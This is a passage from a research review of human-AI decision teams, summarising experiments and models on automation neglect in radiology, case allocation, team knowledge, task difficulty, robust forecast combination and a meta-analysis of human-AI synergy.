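Here R is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. A perfect reasoner gives both terms full weight (b = d = 1) and calculates R after allowing for what they already know from the image. The radiologists' behaviour was best fitted by b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. The radiologists also behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

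Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI makes a prediction that is four times as common among patients who have the condition as among those who don't. If the prediction is based entirely on information the radiologist hasn't considered, the correct estimate is 50%. If it is based only on a shadow the radiologist has already considered, the estimate should stay at 20%. With the weights found in the experiment, the radiologist would estimate about 30% in both cases.

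Automation neglect alone cannot explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse, because giving good evidence too little weight still moves an estimate in the right direction. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can move it in the wrong one. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist suspects it with 60% confidence, and the AI puts the probability at 30%. Because the AI's lower estimate is based on the same image, it may be a reason for the radiologist to become less sure. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence would instead become more sure, since 30% is well above the usual rate. When the AI's prediction lay between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates where a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

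Agarwal and colleagues checked this account by separating the cases where it predicts the AI should help from those where it predicts harm. The average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' verdict fell by 0.095 in the first group and rose by 0.042 in the second. The researchers also considered whether fear of being sued might make radiologists willing to raise an estimate but not to lower one. That cannot be the full explanation, because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

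The experiment also bears on whether people should commit to an answer before seeing advice. In one version, radiologists judged each patient only once, with or without the AI's prediction. In another, they judged 50 patients without the AI and then judged the same patients with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order of the conditions affected diagnostic quality, although radiologists got faster with practice. This evidence is only indirect, because nobody was randomly assigned to see the advice before or after judging the same patient.

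Finally, Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should decide each case, weighing the harm from errors against the cost of radiologists' time. Given how the radiologists actually behaved, the best policy assigned most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Assistance also slowed radiologists by about 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues recognise that this is a second-best solution. If radiologists combined the two sources correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI assistance, so training might change the recommendation. Alternatively, radiologists could report their estimates and software could combine them with the AI's. But radiologists who knew this might exaggerate their estimates to sway the result, and the experiment did not test how they would respond.

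### Later evidence on assistance and division

Other research has found the same reluctance to give a machine enough weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which people kept giving weight to their own first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate, and its reanalysis of the radiology data suggests similar patterns. Amin and colleagues have built a general theory around the other error, treating shared evidence as independent. In their theory, whether assistance helps, does harm or should be replaced by automation depends on how much the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's and on how capable the AI is.

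Radiologists may reject fewer of an AI's findings as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists still rejected about half.

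The radiologists may have come to agree with the AI more often because they had learned when to trust it, or only because they had stopped questioning it. Follow-up scans provide some evidence about the cases in which they overrode it. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but in other cases treatment could have dissolved the clot before the follow-up scan.

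Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky directly tested ways of dividing decisions between people and AI. They asked people recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from the language model GPT-4o. A first stage, with 1,501 participants, measured how accurate people were at each level of the AI's stated probability. The researchers used these results to predict how well five arrangements would work, then tested all five on new participants. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

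The best arrangement let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with the AI's probability. Hiding that probability from people made no detectable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work rather than from combining human and AI judgments on the same statement. When people had to decide every statement, seeing the AI's probability improved their accuracy, and a three-level signal worked about as well as an exact figure.

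The fact-checkers underused the AI's advice for a different reason than the radiologists did. They gave its predictions roughly the right weight but were too confident in their own research. Telling people that an AI is accurate might therefore help radiologists but do little for these fact-checkers, who would need to learn how unreliable their research was.

The best division of work between people and AI may change when a newer model replaces an older one. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

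### Knowing who knows what

Dividing cases works when one member can decide a case alone, but the information needed for one decision is often spread among several people. An intensive-care nurse may have noticed a change in a patient's breathing, while a doctor remembers a drug that could explain it. Psychologists use the term transactive memory for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. No member has to remember everything, as long as members know whom to ask and actually ask. Knowing who knows what differs from recognising the better judge, because the least experienced member may be the only one who knows a crucial fact.

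A machine is hard to fit into this kind of memory. People can usually guess what a cardiologist knows, but they may not know what data an AI system has used, and many systems provide information only when someone consults them. Larson (2021), in *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, studied 63 teams that solved problems and did creative tasks, first on their own and then with a newcomer called Vero, who was presented as an AI but secretly played by a person. Members' expectations of AI influenced how they developed a shared knowledge of who knew what. Teams preferred a Vero that contributed to the task itself to one that only helped them work together.

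Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) studied a more realistic setting in *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness*. They observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses, in 45 teams of four, treating a simulated patient with a heart attack, severe injuries or septic shock. The AI agent was a ventilator that continuously adapted its breathing support to the patient, and everyone had at least six months' experience with it. Specialists scored each team's treatment against a checklist of about 30 items.

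The researchers coded 9,850 actions and remarks and looked at what came immediately after a member consulted the ventilator or a colleague. The two responses of interest were proposing a new hypothesis about the patient and speaking up, which meant voicing information that contradicted what others were saying or doing. In the table, a positive z-score means the response followed more often than chance would predict, and a negative one means less often. Scores beyond about ±1.96 are statistically significant.

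| What happened | Better-performing teams | Worse-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| New hypothesis after consulting the AI | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| New hypothesis after consulting a colleague | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Speaking up after consulting the AI | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Speaking up after consulting a colleague | −2.06 | −1.92 |

Better teams did not consult the ventilator significantly more often than worse ones, but they differed in what they did after consulting it. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to challenge a colleague when the contrary information comes from a machine, because the disagreement feels less personal. They also worry that staff could come to rely on the machine to justify their objections and keep equally valid doubts of their own to themselves.

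The study was observational, so it cannot show that consulting the ventilator caused better care. A team that was already thinking clearly might both check the ventilator and question the diagnosis. Conversation may also explain part of the contrast, since a question to a colleague usually gets an answer, while a worrying reading on a screen tends to prompt a comment. A ventilator also gives information only about breathing, so it is much easier to place in a team's transactive memory than a chatbot that will answer questions about anything.

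### When the facts are spread across the team

A hidden profile is an experimental task in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong choice, and the facts only individual members know point to the right one. Groups often fail at it. They compare the preferences they arrived with, spend too long on shared facts, and give less credit to facts that nobody else can confirm.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, used such a task to test whether an AI member would help. Their 215 participants, mostly university students, formed 81 teams and had to choose one of four candidates for a long-haul pilot job. Each candidate had ten attributes. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good and three bad, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Everyone knew the same 16 of the 40 attributes, which made Gamma look poor. The other 24 were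 spread among the members.

In the first of three conditions, three people worked without an AI. In the second, three people worked with Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 that knew all 40 attributes. In the third, Alex replaced one of the people and knew only what that person would have known. The teams with a chatbot learned that it had relevant information, but not how much.

| | People only | Alex knew everything | Alex knew one member's share |
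|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Followed Alex's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |

Guessing would have picked Gamma 25% of the time. The fully informed chatbot made a large difference, but nearly a third of those teams still chose someone else, even though its recommendation was correct. The partly informed chatbot led teams to bring up more facts than people did alone, but it did not improve their choices. In that condition, every team that chose Gamma had at least one member who had preferred Gamma before the discussion.

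Zercher and colleagues argue that Alex created new imbalances. When only Alex had a fact, nobody could confirm it, and teams became suspicious. They trusted the partly informed Alex less than other teams trusted the fully informed one, questioned its answers more and asked it to repeat information more often. They also discussed Alex's unshared facts more than their own. This attention did not help them combine its facts with theirs, and most teams chose a candidate they had liked from the start.

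However, the teams that were suspicious of the partly informed Alex's recommendation and rejected it were right to do so, because its share of the facts had led it to recommend a poor candidate. Their error was to reject its facts as well. A human colleague with the same incomplete information would also have recommended the wrong person, but the others would have known that this colleague had seen only part of the file. The teams lacked this transactive memory about Alex. Telling them that Alex had seen only 24 of the 40 attributes, and having it list facts without recommending anyone, might have worked better, though the experiment did not test this.

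The success of the fully informed Alex is also weak evidence about teamwork, because a member who knows everything doesn't need the others. The partly informed Alex worked with two people instead of three, so those teams differed from the others in the number of people as well as in the chatbot's knowledge. Zercher and colleagues adjusted their measures of discussion for team size, but they could not remove the difference itself.

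### Order and structure with more than two members

In a team of three or more, someone has to decide which members confer before the others join in. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of participants among the design choices that emerged from workshops on combining people and AI. Extra members bring more abilities, but the team then has to combine more opinions into one decision. Designers must also choose whether the AI should offer its views unprompted or only when asked, and whether information should arrive continuously, in stages or only when conditions change. The list can help designers notice choices they might otherwise make by accident, but it does not rank the options.

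Learning to defer also extends to larger teams. In 2022, Hemmer and colleagues trained a classifier together with a system that sends each case either to the classifier or to one of several human experts. Such a system chooses who decides, but it does not specify how to combine several members' opinions on the same case.

Ferrario (2026) treats that problem mathematically in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. The paper represents each way of working as a tree, in which two members' judgments combine into one, that result combines with another judgment, and so on until a single answer remains. If the members' order is fixed, there are two trees for three members, five for four members and 14 for five.

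Suppose a specialist, an assistant and an AI estimate the width of a tumour at 20, 26 and 32 mm, and the team takes a plain average at every step. If the specialist and the assistant confer first, they agree on 23 mm, and including the AI's estimate raises the result to 27.5 mm. If the assistant consults the AI first, they arrive at 29 mm, and including the specialist's estimate lowers it to 24.5 mm. In both cases, whoever joins last gets half the total weight. Mahmoodi and colleagues found that people in pairs tend to give each other equal weight. In a larger team, that tendency could give the most influence to the last member to join.

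The team can correct for this by giving two-thirds of the weight to the first pair's average and one-third to the remaining member. Both trees then produce 26 mm, the plain average of all three. Ferrario proves more generally that a team using weighted averages can change its structure without changing its performance, provided that it adjusts the weights at each step. A hospital could then choose the structure that suits its working day, but only if its staff knew how many opinions were already included in the figure they received.

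Ferrario also asks when a team can beat a perfect chooser, who always picks the member closest to the truth on the case at hand. A team that only selects one member's answer cannot. When the members estimate a quantity, averaging can sometimes beat the chooser, because one may guess too high and another too low. Averaging cannot do this when they give probabilities for a yes-or-no question. If the patient is ill and two doctors say 70% and 80%, any average is worse than the 80%. Beating the chooser would require a rule that can give a probability higher or lower than both opinions. For example, if the condition was as likely as not to begin with, two independent judges who each say 80% can together justify about 94%.

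Ferrario suggests that the perfect chooser may be the right benchmark where the stakes are high, but even a team that greatly improved on its best member would usually fail to meet it. The theory also assumes that each member's judgment is fixed before the judgments are combined. But in a real clinic, an assistant who would have said 26 mm may change that estimate after seeing the AI's 32 mm.

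## Task uncertainty and difficulty

Cases are hard for different reasons, so an arrangement that suits one hard case may be a poor choice for another. Researchers use "uncertainty" to mean at least four different things, and how much a decision aid can help depends on which of them a case involves.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Task uncertainty usually means that the evidence may be too noisy to settle the answer. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the one ship out of six that was reacting to their own ship's movements. Every ship made about a quarter of its moves at random, so a harmless ship could seem to be giving chase for a while. An automated aid that relies on the same moves will often make the same mistakes as the person. It can help by keeping better track of the moves, but it can't remove the noise, so waiting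 for more evidence may help more than a second opinion.

A case may also be unlike those the machine was built on. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, gives the example of a driverless car that must follow a traffic officer's gestures. The gestures are immediately clear to most drivers, but software built for ordinary traffic may misread them. The machine's past accuracy is then a poor guide to how well it will perform, and trusting its advice as usual can do harm.

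Sources disagree about whether people make up for the machine's weakness in unfamiliar cases. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) states that people can outperform AI on such cases. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on unfamiliar examples in three challenging tasks. Both could be true, because people may be better on some unfamiliar cases without knowing which ones, and a machine that is less accurate on these cases may still be more accurate than the person.

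Even a much weaker member can improve a decision if it has information the other lacks and that information reaches whoever makes the decision. In another of Cummings's examples, an automated planner finds the quickest route but has no information about an accident that has blocked it. A driver who has heard about the accident can improve the route without being good at planning. In Hemmer and colleagues' house-price experiment, people likewise contributed when only they could see a photograph of the house.

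Finally, people may not know how reliable the machine is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) describes a scientist who asks a language model to predict the results of many possible experiments. The predictions are very easy to get, but the scientist can find out how good they are only by running the experiments. Until then, the scientist may ignore good predictions or follow bad ones. Outcome feedback gradually reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't make noisy evidence clearer.

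### Whose accuracy falls faster

People may benefit more from help on hard cases because they have more room to improve. Someone who is right 93% of the time can gain at most seven percentage points, while someone who is right 69% of the time can gain up to 31. But the same cases may also be hard for the machine, and a person who can't judge a case will struggle to check advice about it.

Which side is right depends on whether the person's or the aid's accuracy falls faster as cases get harder. In the table, both have a d′ of 3 on easy cases. On hard cases the person's d′ falls to 1, while the aid's stays at 3 or falls to 1 or 0.5. The figures come from the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* for an aid that gives only a verdict. They assume that the person and the aid make independent errors, that the two possible answers are correct equally often, and that there is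 no bias towards either answer.

| Cases | Person alone | Aid alone | Best possible pair | Pair that assumes the aid is 93% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.3% | 93.3% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Hard, aid as good as before | 69.1% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Hard, aid falls as far as the person | 69.1% | 69.1% | 74.2% | 69.6% |
| Hard, aid falls further | 69.1% | 59.9% | 70.5% | 60.5% |

The aid adds at most four points on easy cases. On hard cases it adds 24 points if its accuracy holds up, five if its accuracy falls as far as the person's, and little more than one if it falls further.

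The last column shows the result for someone who has grown used to the aid on easy cases and doesn't notice that it is worse on hard ones. In the bottom row, this person would do nearly nine points better without the aid. Amin and colleagues describe the benefit of assistance as the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for using it badly. In this row, the information is worth 1.4 points and the penalty is 10.

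Which row applies often depends on why the cases are hard. Amin, Yin and Khanna used a set of images in which people recognised ordinary objects well but confused dog breeds. People find breeds hard because they lack the knowledge, which a machine can get from labelled photographs. If the photographs were badly blurred, the machine would probably struggle too.

Demonstrability, or how easily an answer can be shown to be correct, matters as well as difficulty, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. When Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, at least one was often close to the right answer and easy to verify. In the deception tasks, people often caught malicious intentions that the model had missed. On other questions, people trusted the suggestions too much, even though their knowledge of culture and context may have given them an advantage.

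Experiments often ignore these differences. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that studies often leave out task difficulty. An average over all cases could hide a gain of 24 points on some hard cases and a loss of nine on others. (These figures concern decision tasks, where *AutoAnalysis* found that AI outperformed people. On creation tasks the two performed more alike.)

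### Easy and difficult shapes

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied task difficulty and the aid's reliability separately in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. In their first experiment, 36 students in Taiwan decided whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. The two shapes in the middle of the range were harder to classify than the two at the ends. Each student completed 400 trials alone, 400 with an aid that was right 82% of the time and 400 with one that was right 50% of the time. After each trial, students learned whether they had been right. Each aid was equally reliable on easy and difficult shapes, so the experiment tested only cases where difficulty affects the person but not the machine.

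Even then, students were only about one percentage point more accurate on difficult shapes with the better aid than alone, and that difference could be due to chance. On easy shapes they were slightly less accurate with it. Wrong advice did more damage on difficult shapes, where accuracy was eight points lower than after right advice, compared with four points lower on easy shapes. This supports the worry that people are worse at checking advice on hard cases.

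Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the aids made decisions more efficient, using the ratio

$$C(t)=\frac{\ln F_{\text{alone}}(t)}{\ln F_{\text{aided}}(t)}$$

where F(t) is the share of responses that people have made by time t. If students have made 50% of their responses by a certain moment when working alone and 60% when aided, C is about 1.4. A value of 1 means that the aid makes no difference. In most conditions the students' results did not differ reliably from 1, although aided decisions were more efficient on difficult shapes than on easy ones. Efficiency fell below 1 when an aid gave wrong advice about an easy shape.

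In a second experiment, another 36 students did the same task, but the two aids and the unaided trials came in random order. The difference in efficiency between easy and difficult shapes disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students found it hard to keep track of which aid was reliable and instead checked each piece of advice. The better aid clearly raised accuracy on difficult shapes compared with both the weaker aid and no aid, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that mixing the aids removed the benefit on those shapes.

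The result may be stronger in the second analysis partly because it included everyone. In the first, Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were right less than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice about a difficult shape. They took this as a sign of inattention, but people who followed the aid closely would also have scored poorly on these trials, and they would have gained from the aid on most others.

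### Using advice on harder tasks

People may underuse an aid even when a hard task makes it more valuable. Under the contingent cutoff model, someone with a d′ of 1 should shift their criterion twice as far after each of the aid's verdicts as someone with a d′ of 2.

Suppose two people, one with an easier task than the other, each have a 93% reliable aid and shift their decision thresholds by only 0.6 standard deviations in response to its advice. Bartlett and McCarley estimated roughly this shift in their experiments with coloured dots. The person with the easier task improves from 84.1% to 92.6% accuracy, about two points short of the ideal. The person with the harder task improves from 69.1% to 83.7%, a bigger gain but almost ten points short of the ideal. An aid can therefore help most on a hard task even though people use it worst there. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found their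 largest shortfalls in just these conditions. They conclude that people do not increase their reliance on an aid enough when it gets better or the task gets harder.

Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, looked at what people do instead. In two experiments, participants judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present. The average readings for "signal" and "noise" differed between groups, which made the task harder for some participants than for others. The researchers then compared three explanations of how participants used an aid's verdicts:

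1. They always shift their criterion, but by too little.
2. They defer to the aid completely on some trials.
3. They choose at random between these two strategies on each trial.

The mixture fitted best, which suggests that people do both. This may be why Bartlett and McCarley had found the first two about equally good at explaining their data. If so, teaching people to shift further would correct only part of the problem, because whenever they defer completely, they discard their own evidence, including strong evidence that could have exposed an error by the aid.

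### The influence model and a collision-avoidance aid

In 2024 Wickens and colleagues proposed an influence model of what makes people depend on automation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) lists its four factors: the aid's reliability, the difficulty of the problem, the aid's transparency, and the degree of automation. Transparency is how well people can understand what the aid is doing and why. The degree of automation is higher when an aid recommends an action than when it only diagnoses the situation.

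Difficulty has two opposing effects in this model. People may rely on an aid more when they find a problem hard, even if they would do better alone. But the aid may also make more mistakes on hard problems, and people who notice these mistakes may trust and follow it less. This makes their decisions worse if the aid is still better than they are.

Trust and dependence are separate in the model because different things affect them. A heavy workload, for example, may lead people to follow an aid more without trusting it more. In a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, changes in reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence.

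Pharmer and colleagues tested which effect of difficulty is stronger. They asked 56 psychology students to steer a simulated ship away from another, with advice from an aid called Caskade. A problem was difficult if the ships were on course to pass very close to each other, which made it hard to see whether turning left or right was safer. Caskade made more errors on these problems. Half the students also saw a figure for its confidence.

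| Difficulty | Aid's advice correct | Confidence shown | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 75–80% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 73% | 70–74% | 73.4% |
| High | 59% | 65–69% | 64.3% |

Pharmer and colleagues expected students to follow the aid more on difficult problems, but the students followed it less. The researchers infer that students noticed the aid's errors and lost trust in it. However, difficulty and the aid's reliability changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Following the aid less may also have been reasonable when it was right only 59% of the time. The students could sometimes spot bad advice, since they followed 75% of correct recommendations and 57% of wrong ones.

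The confidence figures had no detectable effect on trust, compliance or safety. They were also not very informative, because Caskade's stated confidence ranged only from 65% to 80% while its accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%. A display that reflected its accuracy more closely might have worked better.

Another form of transparency looked more promising. In an earlier experiment with 72 students, the instructions explained that Caskade took the rules of navigation into account. The rules favour turning right to pass behind the other ship, but students still followed 61% of correct recommendations to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues consider this an improvement on a previous study without the explanation, but they give that study's figure as 48% in one place and 63% in another, so it isn't clear whether compliance improved. The aid's method of calculation also changed between the studies.

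### Deciding while evidence accumulates

In Patton and colleagues' ship-detection task, people could reduce the uncertainty by waiting. The 126 participants included in the analysis moved their own ship between five and 35 times and watched how the six other ships responded. They then identified the hostile ship and said whether it was hunting them or shadowing them from a distance. From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the ship whose movements best matched one of these patterns.

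Participants were right about half the time alone and 75% of the time with the aid, while the aid was right 87% of the time. This comparison slightly understates participants' accuracy, because they had to pick the right ship and name the right behaviour, while the aid only had to pick the ship. When participants picked the right ship, they also named the right behaviour 93% of the time, so they must have picked the right ship in about 81% of aided trials.

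They accepted the aid's choice in 87% of all trials and in 71% of those where it was wrong. In 100 typical trials, they rejected about four of its 13 wrong choices and nine of its 87 right ones. They were better than chance at telling right choices from wrong ones, but right choices were so much more common that their rejections did more harm than good.

People also decided sooner with the aid, after about 16 moves compared with 20 alone. In simulations, the aid needed about 24 moves to approach its highest accuracy of 94%, so participants often stopped before it was most reliable. Deciding early may be sensible in a real emergency, but it caused some of the shortfall in accuracy, as did misjudging the advice.

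Half the participants also saw an explanation of why the aid had highlighted a ship, such as how many of its recent moves matched a hostile pattern. They trusted the aid slightly more but were no more accurate. Patton and colleagues suggest that remembering the ships' movements left people with little capacity to use the explanation.

The same demand on memory might explain why practice with the aid didn't improve people's own skills. When the researchers removed the aid for the last two trials, accuracy was 50% among those who had seen explanations and 39% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, participants did worse than before they used the aid. Two trials per person are weak evidence about lasting skill, but the results don't suggest that people learn a hard task by watching an aid do it.

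### Allocating work by skill and uncertainty

Cummings proposed assigning tasks to people or machines according to how uncertain the tasks are. The proposal extends a scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Cummings added expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge in very different conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many system failures has more expertise than one who has flown for as many hours without a failure.

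| Kind of behaviour | Example | Cummings's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Keeping an aircraft level and on course | Best candidate for automation if sensors are reliable |
| Rules | Choosing and following an emergency procedure | Possible candidate if the rules are well tested |
| Knowledge | Deciding to land a crippled airliner on a river | Person decides, with automation organising the data |
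| Expertise | Judging an unfamiliar failure from long experience | Person decides, with automation as a teammate |

Uncertainty generally rises from the top of the table to the bottom, and Cummings argued that people's advantage rises with it. But even a simple skill may be unsuitable for automation if sensors are poor or the surroundings are unpredictable. In 2014 Cummings thought that computer vision performed badly under uncertainty and that computers could not yet achieve true expertise.

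Medical diagnosis fits the proposal poorly. Cummings placed it firmly in the domain of experts, but the AI system in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment was more accurate than most of the radiologists, even though X-rays are often ambiguous. The evidence from forecasting is mixed. Byun and Wilder compared people with GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have overtaken. GPT-5's errors were smaller than people's on a benchmark of future events, but larger when predicting the results of social science experiments.

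The record is probably mixed partly because Cummings put different kinds of uncertainty on a single scale. Machines can be very good at weighing noisy evidence if they have learned from thousands of similar cases. People are more likely to have an advantage when a situation is new or the machine lacks an important fact. An ambiguous X-ray and a route blocked by an unreported accident both involve uncertainty, but only the blocked route is a good reason to prefer the person.

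If expertise comes from practice under uncertainty, the proposal to give people only the unusual cases may also leave them with too little practice to be useful when the machine fails.

### When a machine of unknown quality is sure to help

Byun and Wilder ask when a person can be certain of benefiting from a machine without knowing how accurate it is. In their basic model, a person and a machine each forecast a quantity, such as the effect of a drug. The person knows how good their own forecasts are and can easily compare them with the machine's, but doesn't know how closely the machine's forecasts follow the truth. The person wants a way of using the machine that will reduce their average squared error whatever that relationship turns out to be, within the range they consider possible.

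Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ the highest covariance between the person's errors and the machine's. Let u be the share of the variation in outcomes that the person's own forecasts leave unexplained. If the person already makes the best use of their own information, adding some fixed multiple of the machine's forecast is guaranteed to help exactly when

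$$\gamma < \delta u$$

and the largest reduction in average squared error that they can be sure of is

$$\frac{(\delta u-\gamma)^2}{\text{Var}(m)}$$

where Var(m) is the variance of the machine's forecasts.

Suppose the outcomes and the machine's forecasts both have a variance of 1, and the person's forecasts explain half the variation, so u is 0.5. The person believes that the machine's forecasts have a correlation of at least 0.3 with the truth. If the person's errors are unrelated to the machine's, the person can use the machine's forecasts to reduce their average squared error by at least 4.5%. If the errors might have a correlation of about 0.2, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.5%, and at about 0.3 it disappears. For a better forecaster, whose forecasts explain 80% of the variation, it disappears at a correlation of only about 0.16.

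When the person's and the machine's errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, even a slightly informative machine is enough to help. When their errors tend to go in the same direction, the machine helps only if its forecasts are good or the person's are poor. Byun and Wilder describe this as a movement towards automation, because the person's weakness is then largely the reason for using the machine. Someone who knew exactly how the machine's forecasts related to the truth would have a much easier task, because they could use any information in those forecasts that their own lacked.

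A similar result holds for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. The person keeps their own decision unless the machine's forecast justifies changing it under every level of quality they consider possible. This standard is very cautious, and the many people who would accept a small risk of doing worse in return for a probable improvement could use the machine more often. The guarantee covers only augmentation, so a pair that meets it may still do worse than the machine alone.

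Byun and Wilder then checked whether real forecasts meet the condition. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, people's errors correlated at 0.96 with GPT-5's. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. After statistical adjustment, combining the forecasts cautiously did not measurably improve on the human forecasts. On 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and the combination reduced the average squared error by about 3%.

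The model was also given new instructions meant to make its errors less like people's. On ForecastBench, four of the five new instructions slightly raised the correlation between the model's errors and people's. Only a request for contrarian reasoning lowered it, to 0.50. On the social science experiments, the same request made the correlation negative, at −0.34, while the other two instructions lowered it only a little. With contrarian reasoning, the model's own average squared error on those experiments rose by 23%, but the combined forecasts improved, and their error was about 6% below that of the adjusted human forecasts.

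## Human expertise and relative skill

How much a machine can help depends partly on how good the person already is. A hospital looking for "expert" doctors to work with a machine could mean three things. The first is professional standing, which comes from a title, a licence or years of practice. The second is accuracy on the task, or how often the person is right when working alone, which is how this report has used "member expertise" so far. The third is relative skill, which is that accuracy compared with the machine's.

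A consultant with 20 years' experience and a second-year trainee may be equally accurate on a certain kind of scan, each right about 80% of the time. If the hospital replaces a machine that is right 73% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time, both doctors go from being more accurate than the machine to being less accurate, although their own skill has not changed.

### 106 experiments and 370 results

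The broadest evidence on which of these matters is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they started with, all of which reported scores for people alone, the machine alone and the two together. These papers described 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which produced 370 results.

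Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations. On average, teams did slightly worse than their better member working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They showed a fairly large gain over the person alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but this may be somewhat exaggerated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing such a gain were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better member.

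Results varied widely around the average loss. The pair beat its better member in 140 of 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore looked for features that separated the successes from the failures.

| Condition | Synergy (g) | Augmentation (g) |
|---|---|---|
| People better alone | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Machine better alone | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | 0.65 |
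| Creation tasks | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Experts | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Non-experts | −0.23 | 0.63 |
| Crowdworkers | −0.29 | 0.62 |
| Other participants | −0.14 | 0.66 |
| Machine's explanation shown | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| No explanation | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| Machine's confidence shown | −0.12 | 0.59 |
| No confidence shown | −0.29 | 0.66 |
| Work divided in advance | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Work not divided | −0.24 | 0.64 |

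Relative skill made the biggest difference, and it moved the two measures in opposite directions. Where the machine was better alone, people gained more from it but the pair fell further short of its better member. (Where people were better, synergy and augmentation are the same comparison. The table gives slightly different figures because they come from different statistical models. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed those 121 results separately, both came to 0.39.)

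Neither professional standing nor being a crowdworker made a detectable difference. This is limited evidence, because the experts and non-experts mostly did different tasks with different machines. Comparing doctors reading X-rays with crowdworkers judging hotel reviews can't show how the two groups would differ on the same X-rays. The estimate for experts is also imprecise, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.04.

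Explanations and confidence scores had no significant effect on average, although a later re-analysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that explanations may help when people also get feedback. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, so their positive figure could easily be due to chance. In one, physiotherapists corrected the features a machine used to assess patients, and together they reached 93% accuracy, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the machine alone. In another, a machine classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and people classified the rest. The combination scored 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the machine. In the third, people edited machine-drafted summaries, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote alone.

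Pairs gained significantly more in creation tasks, such as writing a text or producing an image, than in decision tasks, though the gain of 0.19 in creation tasks was not significantly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks combine inspiration, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which a machine can do. Relative skill could also explain much of the difference. In creation tasks, the pair beat the machine by 1.07 and the person by 0.52, so the person must generally have been better than the machine. In decision tasks, the pair beat the machine by only 0.22 and the person by 0.65, so the machine was usually better. If relative skill is the reason, the advantage of creation tasks may disappear once machines write better than most people.

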